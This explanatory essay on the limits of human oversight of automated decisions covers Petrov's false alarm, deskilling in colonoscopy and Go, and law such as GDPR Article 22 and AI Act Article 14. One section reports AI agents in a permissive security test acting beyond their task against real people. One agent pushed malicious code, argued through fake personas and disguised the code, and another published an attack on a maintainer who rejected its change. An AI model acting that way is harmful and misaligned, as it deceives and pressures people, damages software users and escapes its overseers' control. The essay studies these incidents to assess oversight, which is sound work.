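Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was the duty officer at an early-warning centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and soon afterwards four more. The Cold War was especially tense because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov couldn't launch anything himself. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he told them it was a false alarm.

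He later gave several reasons in interviews. He had learned to expect a great many missiles in an American first strike, so five made little sense. He thought the satellite system still had faults, and he knew it well because he was an engineer who had worked on its operating instructions. The staff watching the satellite images could not see any missiles, and ground radar did not confirm an attack. But the lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence at first, because missiles launched from the United States would take several minutes to come into the radar's view.

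An invented example shows why the number of missiles mattered. Suppose that on any night a false alarm is ten times as likely as a real attack. An alarm alone then means about a 9% chance that missiles are coming, which is very high for a nuclear attack. But if only one real attack in 100 would begin with just five missiles, and false alarms often show that few, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Petrov had no such figures, and he later said he had put the odds at about even. He combined the system's report with his understanding of how countries start nuclear wars, which the system did not take into account.

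Petrov had only minutes, because missiles could cross from one country to the other in about half an hour. He also risked a great deal by disagreeing with the satellite warning. If he had been wrong, his superiors would have lost part of the little time they had to respond. No missiles arrived, and investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for launches. Petrov received a reprimand for failing to keep the duty log properly, and no reward at the time.

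Petrov said that his country was lucky to have him on duty, because colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack. He was also lucky that his reasoning fitted the facts. If the United States had begun with a small strike, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack. His case is good evidence that a person who understands a system can recognise an implausible output, but it doesn't show that he prevented a war, since his superiors might have waited for radar before retaliating.

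### The code that a maintainer refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for the British government. In July 2026 it was measuring how well several models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It had deliberately given the AI agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

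In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a small public software project. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, could read the code and refuse it. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, also saw the proposal and warned the maintainer, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting.

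The agent argued back through accounts that appeared to belong to real people. "I don't think your warning is fair," it wrote in one reply (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). The agent altered the code to make it look harmless and kept asking the maintainer to accept the change, while a second account claimed to have reviewed the code and found it useful. Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt his own conclusion.

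The second account looked like an independent opinion, but it came from the same agent and added no evidence. Demir checked the code by running it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage, and asking Claude to help him assess it. The test and Claude's assessment both supported his first judgement. The maintainer then confirmed that the code was malicious and closed the request. An AI model from the same company as the attacking agent helped Demir catch it, but he already suspected the code and had a way to test it.

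Demir and the maintainer had no deadline, so they had time for a proper test. Refusing still took some resolve because the agent made it socially unpleasant. Refusal can also have consequences afterwards. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used plotting library matplotlib describes how an AI agent published an article attacking him after he rejected its code. He believes the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the change.

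AISI found no evidence that its incident had harmed anyone, but it called the margin between success and failure "narrow" in several cases because stopping the agents had depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. AISI's own oversight was much weaker. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July. Its staff could have stopped the agents at any time, but they didn't discover the actions until 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. They then shut everything down within an hour. AISI says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

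In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said that describing the agents as having "gone rogue" can hide the human decisions that made the incident possible. AISI had asked them to hack and given them the means. Her criticism of the test's design is fair, but in some runs the agents went beyond their task even though they had everything they needed to complete it properly. AISI can't yet say how likely this would be outside such permissive tests, or how far the agents understood that the people were real.

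### Power, knowledge and time

The cases differed in how far they met the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues propose. The row on Lavender is based on the officers' account.

| | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's doctors | Could refuse to sign, at least on paper | Saw no patient file | Approved claims in batches | Scorecards rewarded speed |
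| Lavender officers | Approved each name, but were to treat the list almost as an order | Checked only the target's sex | Dozens of targets a day, 20 seconds each | Under pressure to produce targets |
| Petrov | Could advise his commanders | Knew the system, but couldn't see what had triggered it | Minutes, under great stress | Wanted to avoid passing on a false warning |
| Maintainer and student | Maintainer could refuse, student could only warn | Could read and run the code | No deadline | Wanted to keep the software safe |

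The reviewers at Cigna and in the Israeli army had a formal say but lacked the information to use it well. More authority would have helped little if they still couldn't see the patient's history or who was holding the phone. Petrov's knowledge was also incomplete, but it helped him judge whether the warning was plausible.

Cigna's doctors had the least time for each case, although the patients had already had their tests and the company could have taken another week over the bills. Cigna set that pace to save money. By the officers' account, the army also chose much of its pace when it widened its list to tens of thousands of junior militants. Petrov faced real urgency and still spent longer on one warning than B. says he spent on each target.

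The software case also shows that no single person has to meet all four conditions. The student had the knowledge but couldn't reject the change, and the student's warning helped the maintainer, who could. This works only if the person who notices a problem can reach the person with the power to act.

### Cases known by their outcome

People heard about these cases because something dramatic happened, or nearly did. An insurer whose doctors read every file is unlikely to become a news story. Software maintainers reject bad code without anyone reporting it, and those who accept malicious code may never find out. So nobody can estimate how often review works by counting famous successes and failures.

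The outcome can also make a decision look better or worse than it was. If 100 officers each dismiss a warning because it looks odd, and 99 of the warnings are false, 99 officers will look wise and one will look negligent, although they all reasoned the same way. To judge the habit, we would need to know how often such warnings are real, and how much harm comes from dismissing a real one or acting on a false one. AISI's investigation is more informative because its staff reviewed all 122 runs, not only the one that had triggered the alarm. But they were counting the agents' behaviour, and one refused change is too little evidence to estimate how often maintainers would catch such code.

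The evidence behind the cases is uneven too. The PxDx figures come from internal documents, but the company disputes what they mean. We know Petrov's reasoning mainly from what he said years later, when he already knew the alarm had been false. The pilots who "remembered" cues that had never appeared are a reason to treat such memories with caution.

The army could settle much of the dispute over Lavender by publishing records of how many men analysts removed from the list and how long they spent on each name. The Israeli legal scholar Tal Mimran, whom Elliott cites, says that lawyers and commanders sometimes rejected targets the machine proposed. With these records, outsiders could compare his account with B.'s. A rejection rate close to zero would support the officers, because the army's own check found that about one name in ten was wrong.

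## Whether judgement survives regular use of AI

Petrov doubted the satellite warning partly because he had helped to write the system's operating instructions. The hotline workers in Allegheny County had learned to read the county's records before the county introduced its tool. They and Petrov had not learned these skills by approving a machine's decisions. If practical wisdom comes from making decisions and seeing how they turn out, as Aristotle thought, a person who only approves decisions may slowly lose it, and a newcomer may never acquire it. Deskilling is the loss of an ability because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice.

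### Ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of the problem. It describes industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator took over if something went wrong. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an operator who has watched the computer for years may overshoot like a beginner. Yet operators take over only when something has gone wrong, and the plant then needs a better operator than usual.

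Knowledge also fades. People most easily recall what they often use, and Bainbridge argued that operators come to understand a plant only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practice leaves them with facts they can't apply. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack that experience. Similarly, radiologists at a hospital that adopts a CT tool might review its results well for years, and the hospital might notice the problem only when those who trained without the tool retire.

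Bainbridge also called it impossible for a person to supervise a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. That is too strong when the reviewer knows something the computer doesn't, as the hotline workers did. But a reviewer who has only the computer's data must rely on her skill, and each year that she doesn't practise it, she becomes less able to check the computer's decisions.

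Her main remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or to give them a simulator if that was impractical. Because a simulator can't reproduce unforeseen faults, she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training. She drew on engineering experience and earlier experiments, and didn't measure how fast skills fade.

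### Wisdom without practice

In *AI and Phronesis* (2022), the philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman apply a similar argument to practical wisdom. They argue that AI would still be worrying if its decisions became fairer than people's, because people would exercise less judgement. A judge already does so when following sentencing guidelines, as does a manager whose software sorts the applicants. Judgement depends on practice, so they fear that losing enough of these occasions could weaken it even in decisions that people still make themselves. They also share Aristotle's view that exercising judgement is part of living well, so its loss would matter even if machines did everything better.

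People harmed by bad human judgement may object to leaving decisions with humans just to keep them in practice. A defendant jailed because of a judge's prejudice, for example, has little reason to accept that so judges can maintain their skills. If a machine is fairer, a wise judge might hand the decision over. Eisikovits and Feldman take this objection seriously, but reply that people value the ability to judge as well as good outcomes, so society should at least discuss trading one for the other before doing so. Their reply leaves open how much unfairness the defendant should accept.

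People also defer to doctors and engineers all the time without obviously becoming less wise. So the argument depends on how much practice judgement needs, and on whether practice in one kind of decision maintains it in others. We can't settle these questions by philosophy without evidence. For example, a judge who stops deciding bail might or might not get worse at sentencing.

A middle course is to keep reasoning while taking the machine's answer seriously. A judge could work out a sentence herself, read the program's recommendation and the explanation for it, and try to understand any difference before she decides. She would practise on every case and could learn from her mistakes. If the program were always right, her work would not improve the sentences, but it might still be worthwhile, just as people walk for their health when they could take a bus. However, a court with a long backlog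 may not have time for this, and it works only if the program can show what its recommendation was actually based on.

In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, Vallor (2017) accepts that past automation eventually replaced lost skills with better ones, by creating new and richer kinds of work in which people could develop expertise and wisdom. But she warns that present technical, political and economic conditions may break this pattern, because machine expertise, or something that only looks like it, is becoming a convenient substitute for human expertise. She thinks people can still change those conditions, and that the only acceptable use of AI is to support the growth of human wisdom.

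### Fewer adenomas found in Poland

The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then switched the tool on or off by date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The study mainly compared examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with examinations done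 without AI in the three months after.

| | Before AI | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Colonoscopies that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

In colonoscopies done without AI, the adenoma detection rate was 6.0 percentage points lower than before AI was introduced (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four centres, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex didn't remove the difference. Even with AI on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before, though that difference could be due to chance.

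A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in Budzyń and colleagues' study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Their total workload probably rose by less than these figures imply, because the extra examinations partly replaced screening. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. The researchers could adjust only for differences that the centres had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

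Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study has no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera. Doctors inspect the bowel during withdrawal, so a doctor who hurries is likely to find less.

The decline also varied greatly between doctors. The detection rate of the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. By these figures, the women account for about two thirds of the missing detections. Their starting rate was unusually high, and an unusually good three months is often followed by more ordinary ones even if nothing has changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest this explanation, known as regression to the mean, for the centres that started with the highest rates.

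Even if AI caused the fall, it may reflect a change of habit rather than "deskilling". After the tool arrived, the doctors still performed 648 of these colonoscopies without it, about four fifths of the earlier number, so they still got plenty of practice. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. The doctors may have become used to the marks on the screen and searched less actively when there were none. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they used AI, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. A change of habit can harm patients as much as a loss of ability, but it should be easier to reverse.

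It is also uncertain whether these patients were harmed. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before. They found cancer in six patients before the change and eight after it, too few to show a difference. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats such evidence as a signal that needs further testing.

If the effect is real, a trial can exaggerate the benefit of an AI tool when the doctors in its comparison group have already come to depend on AI. In the months after the tool was introduced, the detection rate was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, so AI appeared to help. But the same doctors had achieved 28.4% before they had the tool. Zhou replies that nobody can tell whether this happened in earlier trials without checking whether the doctors in them had been using AI.

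### After the tool is gone

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, tested whether any loss of skill lasts. It followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

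| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After they lost it, their results did not differ significantly from those at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed throughout. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish study found a temporary effect, because it tested doctors who were still using AI on other days. On this view, the effect disappears when doctors stop using AI, which would fit a change of habit.

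But the trial doesn't rule out lasting harm. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a final detection rate between about 23% and 31%, and the bottom of that range would be a fall nearly as large as the Polish one. AI also never improved their detection, so they may not have relied on it enough for their own skills to weaken.

For the less experienced doctors, the last stage came on average about 17 months after the first. They might have improved over that time anyway, so an unchanged result could hide a loss of skill. The trial had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout. Three of the seven doctors also performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each after AI was removed.

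Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after the AI tool became available. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved faster, while weaker doctors did not change significantly. These results are reassuring about longer-term use, but doctors can learn a lot in three years for reasons unrelated to AI. Together, the three studies give some reason to worry about doctors who alternate between working with and without AI, but they don't show that experts permanently lose their skill.

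### Learning with an assistant

Trainees who learn with AI may never acquire the skills that experts risk losing. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that these doctors detected more adenomas when they had AI. It names the effect on trainees' later work without AI as the priority question for future research. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved the quality of doctors' later colonoscopies. But the study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily have affected the result.

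A school experiment gives clearer evidence that a tool's design matters. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high school pupils mathematics tutors based on GPT-4. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* summarises the results. Pupils with unrestricted access did better while practising but worse when they later worked without the tutor. A second version of the tutor, with safeguards designed to support learning, largely avoided this harm.

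Suppose a pupil can't solve 3*x* + 5 = 20. An unrestricted AI tutor gives her *x* = 5 when she asks. A tutor built for learning might ask what she could subtract from both sides, so that she has to find the next step herself. She hands in the right answer either way, and a teacher who saw only her practice work couldn't tell whether she had learned to solve equations.

A hospital can make the same mistake if it judges its trainees only by their results with AI. A trainee may produce excellent reports because the tool finds the bleeds, and her supervisors would discover this only by testing her without it. The pupils were still learning school mathematics, though, and using AI may not affect an experienced radiologist, who already knows how to read a scan, in the same way.

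### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional players of the board game Go got better at making their own decisions after AI surpassed them. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other programs soon became better than any human. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used a later program, KataGo, to compare the chance of winning after each player's move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move.

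Decision quality changed little for 66 years and then rose markedly after 2016. Players may not consult a program during a match, so they made these better decisions by themselves.

The players also became more inventive. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that created a sequence not previously played in their records. After the programs appeared, players made this move earlier in the game. Before then, these new moves had scored about 0.61 points lower than familiar ones on the study's index of decision quality. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09 points, because new moves had improved by about 1.11 points and familiar ones by about 0.60.

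Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had only memorised the programs' moves. They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice and found a similar improvement in the rest. Move quality also rose after move 20, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. It also rose in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred moves, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. A player could still have memorised a program's second-best moves or general patterns, but that begins to look like ordinary learning.

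Like the Polish study, this is a before-and-after comparison without a control group. It is more convincing because a sudden improvement after 66 nearly flat years is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the analysis covers only the first 60 moves of each game, so it doesn't show whether players also improved in the endgame.

An earlier study suggests that watching a better player wasn't enough. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020. For each move, they calculated a gap:

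gap = *V*(position after the program's move) − *V*(position after the player's move).

Here *V* is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning. A gap of zero means the player's move was as good as the program's. The average gap was about 3.5 percentage points.

AlphaGo had shown players only its moves. From October 2017, free programs such as Leela Zero also showed how they rated each position and how they would respond if a player tried something else. The players improved after these programs became available, which the researchers took as evidence that people learn from seeing an AI system's reasoning. But the free programs also let every professional practise at home against a superhuman opponent, and some of the improvement may have come from that extra practice.

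### When AI use trains judgement

A Go professional uses AI very differently from someone who reviews its decisions. She studies with the program at home but still chooses every move in a match. She soon learns whether she won, and the program can then show her which moves lost her the game. Her career depends on getting better. A benefits officer who reviews 300 proposed decisions a day starts from the machine's answer and may never learn whether the claimants she refused deserved help, and her manager may reward her for speed.

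These differences suggest several conditions under which using AI could maintain or improve judgement. The studies test them unevenly.

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People work out an answer before they get the machine's | The experiment with school pupils supports this for learners, since a tutor with safeguards largely avoided the harm |
| People can see the machine's reasons and try alternatives | Go players improved once they could, but they also gained a better training partner |
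| People soon learn whether they were right | Go players did, but neither Go study tested the effect of feedback separately |
| People regularly work without AI | The Polish doctors did, and their detection rate still fell |
| People have the time and motivation to learn | Plausible from the comparison with Go, but untested in these studies |

The Polish result casts some doubt on a popular remedy, regular practice without AI, because the doctors already worked without it on many days. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* recommends such practice, much as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot. It describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may lose the feel for what a contract leaves out. Nobody had designed the Polish doctors' days without AI as training, however. Practice might work better if doctors knew its purpose and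 learned afterwards what they had missed.

Practising without AI may also harm patients. Suppose a hospital performs 10,000 colonoscopies a year, and AI raises its detection rate from 30% to 35%. If the hospital switches the tool off for one examination in ten, about 50 patients a year go home with an adenoma that the tool would have helped to find. On these figures, the practice is worthwhile only if it raises detection in the other 9,000 examinations by more than about 0.6 percentage points, or if the hospital expects to lose the tool for long periods.

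People who review scans or benefit claims can practise without depriving anyone of the machine's help. A radiologist can record her own reading of one scan in ten before she sees the tool's, and then use both, though this takes extra time. If the hospital later tells her what each patient turned out to have, she gets feedback much like a Go player's, and the hospital learns how well she reads without help.

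Moral judgement is harder to train this way, because a judge can't check her sentence against a correct answer. She has to learn from people who challenge her reasons, such as colleagues and appeal judges. If they all started from the same program's recommendation, they may be less able to tell her where she went wrong.

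## What the law counts as meaningful review

Practice and feedback cost money, and an organisation that bought an AI system to save money may prefer a quick signature. Several laws therefore require human involvement in consequential decisions, and courts and regulators have had to work out what kind of involvement counts. A signature can't be enough, because people can sign without reviewing anything. Former employees said Cigna's doctors signed denials without opening the patients' files.

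### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the GDPR's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side of the case and contest the decision.

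Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender could try to escape it by hiring someone to click "confirm" on every refusal. Europe's data protection regulators said in guidelines first adopted in 2017 that an organisation can't avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement. The oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it, the regulators treat the decision as solely automated.

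Authority is roughly what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, while competence and data fall under their term epistemic access. The regulators' test gives less weight to the reviewer's motives and state of mind. Someone with full authority and long experience may still approve everything because she is tired or because her bonus depends on speed.

In Britain, which kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) adds that reviewers must weigh and interpret a system's recommendation and consider other factors. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put this idea into statute by defining a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, but it also relaxed the limits on many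 such decisions.

A proposed reform of the GDPR would have weakened Article 22 in the EU too. The digital rights group EDRi (2026), which opposed the change, says the proposal moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states dropped this change in a later draft.

### When a score is the decision

A bank employee may have full authority to approve a loan and still decide very little, because another company's credit score has in effect determined the outcome. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), addressed this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

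SCHUFA is a German company that supplies lenders with scores estimating how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

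Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. Whether it had significant effects depended on how lenders used it, and the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. Because lenders drew "strongly" on the score, the CJEU held that producing it was a decision under Article 22.

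The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as an automated decision. SCHUFA would then not have to give OQ meaningful information about the logic behind her score. A lender generally doesn't have that information, so OQ would have a right to an explanation but no way to make either company provide it.

The judgment means that scoring of this kind is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies and its safeguards are in place. It didn't ban credit scoring or award OQ a loan. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided a valid exception, because that law regulated how companies use scores but not how they produce them.

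The CJEU's important step for human review was to look at how far the outcome depended on the machine. A person's presence at the bank did not change its answer. But "strongly" is vague. Refusal in almost all cases is enough, but the judgment gives no figure, so a lender that rejects 70% of low scorers can't be sure whether the ruling applies. Frequent agreement with the score may also just mean that the score is accurate. That possibility hardly affects what SCHUFA owes the applicant, who needs to know how the company calculated her score either way, but it matters to anyone judging whether a loan officer did her job.

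### Article 14 of the AI Act

While Article 22 protects people who are subject to decisions, the EU's AI Act mostly regulates AI systems as products. Article 14 requires the providers of high-risk systems, usually the companies that develop them, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. Each of these requirements applies as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

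Article 14 is unusual for a law in naming a psychological bias. It requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, though, since Skitka and colleagues found that training people about the bias didn't help them notice problems the machine had missed.

A provider could therefore comply with much of Article 14 by supplying a clear display, a warning about bias and a working override button, even if the people using them catch few errors. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a minimum detection rate or requires anyone to measure the actual rate.

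The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The word "separately" matters because the EDPS distinguishes a second reviewer who checks the first one's decision from two who assess a case at the same time without knowing each other's answer. In the second arrangement, neither reviewer can influence the other. The rule can prevent a wrongful arrest, but it doesn't help when the system misses a wanted person. EU or national law may also waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and a false match in those fields can deprive someone of their liberty.

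As of October 2026, none of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but shortly before that date the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to postpone them. According to the National Law Review, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The law firm Garrigues notes that they start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A CT tool sold as a medical device would normally belong to the second group.

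The AI Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A bank that keeps an old scoring system unchanged might therefore never come under Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply regardless, by August 2030 according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to systems of any age.

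### What an inspector could check

An inspector can't tell from words such as "competence" and "authority" what to look for in an office. The EDPS paper of September 2025 disclaims any legal interpretation, but its advice can serve as practical tests.

Caseload is the simplest thing for an inspector to check. A loan officer who receives 120 files in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. If a file takes ten minutes to read, she can't have considered all the relevant data in most of them, and the inspector can work this out without watching her. The time needed depends on the task. The EDPS points out that a person can quickly confirm that a photograph shows someone driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is committing an offence.

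Formal authority to override a system has little effect if managers discourage its use. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the result, but according to the EDPS, they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. In Australia, staff were supposed to review the debt notices that the Robodebt system sent to people on benefits, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. An inspector could ask to see the targets and what happened to the last few employees who overrode the system.

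Training should include real examples of the system's failures, along with guidance on which kind of error does more harm. The ICO also expects organisations to train and support their reviewers. But training doesn't remove a conflict of interest. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some worked with an AI system designed to reduce bias and others with one that wasn't. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers like these may see no reason to correct an unfair refusal, even if they have the skill and power to do so.

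Finally, an inspector can ask for records of how often reviewers override the system, and why. An external audit of VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence in Spain, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Like the approval rates for coding agents, that figure doesn't prove rubber-stamping by itself. An inspector would also need to know whether officers departed from the system more often when it later turned out to be wrong. The legal scholar Johann Laux, whose ideas the EDPS discusses, wants organisations to publish the results of tests of their human oversight, which would let outsiders see whether that oversight works.

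### California's rule on dismissals

California has taken a different approach for employees. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to ban dismissals by software alone because he thought it too broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). A narrower bill became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its text appears in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

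An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies on one "primarily", it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. This reviewer can use the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as a supervisor's evaluations, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must give a dismissed employee written notice that it relied primarily on a system and that a human reviewed the result. The employee can also ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

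This is more specific than Article 22 because it tells the reviewer what to look for and what follows if she doesn't find it. It also changes who has to prove what. Once it is established that an employer used such a system, the employer must show that it did not rely on it primarily or that it followed the rules. That should encourage employers to keep records. (The clause refers to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", apparently wording from an earlier draft, so employers may dispute whether it covers dismissals.)

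The reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it, which weakens the check. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a packer because her scanner recorded long periods without activity. If the scanner was broken, the raw records will show the same gaps, and a reviewer who reads only those records will confirm the mistake. The reviewer would discover the fault by asking the packer or her supervisor, which the law allows but doesn't require. Being asked to corroborate the output may also lead the reviewer to look mainly for evidence that supports it.

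Legislators narrowed the bill as they amended it. As late as June, it also covered "deactivation", which can mean a gig worker losing access to the app that provides the work, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). Earlier versions let workers sue and gave them a copy of 12 months of their data. Under the final version, the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, but these officials can also seek other remedies in court, including punitive damages.

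### Green's objection

Ben Green would see a common flaw in many of these rules. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without a person, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human input. In his view, they all assume that people can provide the oversight required, and the evidence suggests that they generally can't.

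This is why he warns that such policies can legitimise flawed algorithms. If critics call a tool unreliable, an agency can respond by promising that an official will make every final decision, even though the official has no way to spot the tool's errors. The EDPS describes a similar pattern with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge its recommendations.

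Green would therefore make institutional oversight, rather than human oversight, the main way of regulating government algorithms. An agency could adopt an algorithm only after a democratic process had approved its justification for doing so and its evidence that the planned oversight works. For example, a benefits agency might test its officers on several hundred old claims with known answers, giving them the tool's proposals, some of them wrong. If the officers and the tool together did no better than the tool alone, the agency couldn't cite the officers as a safeguard.

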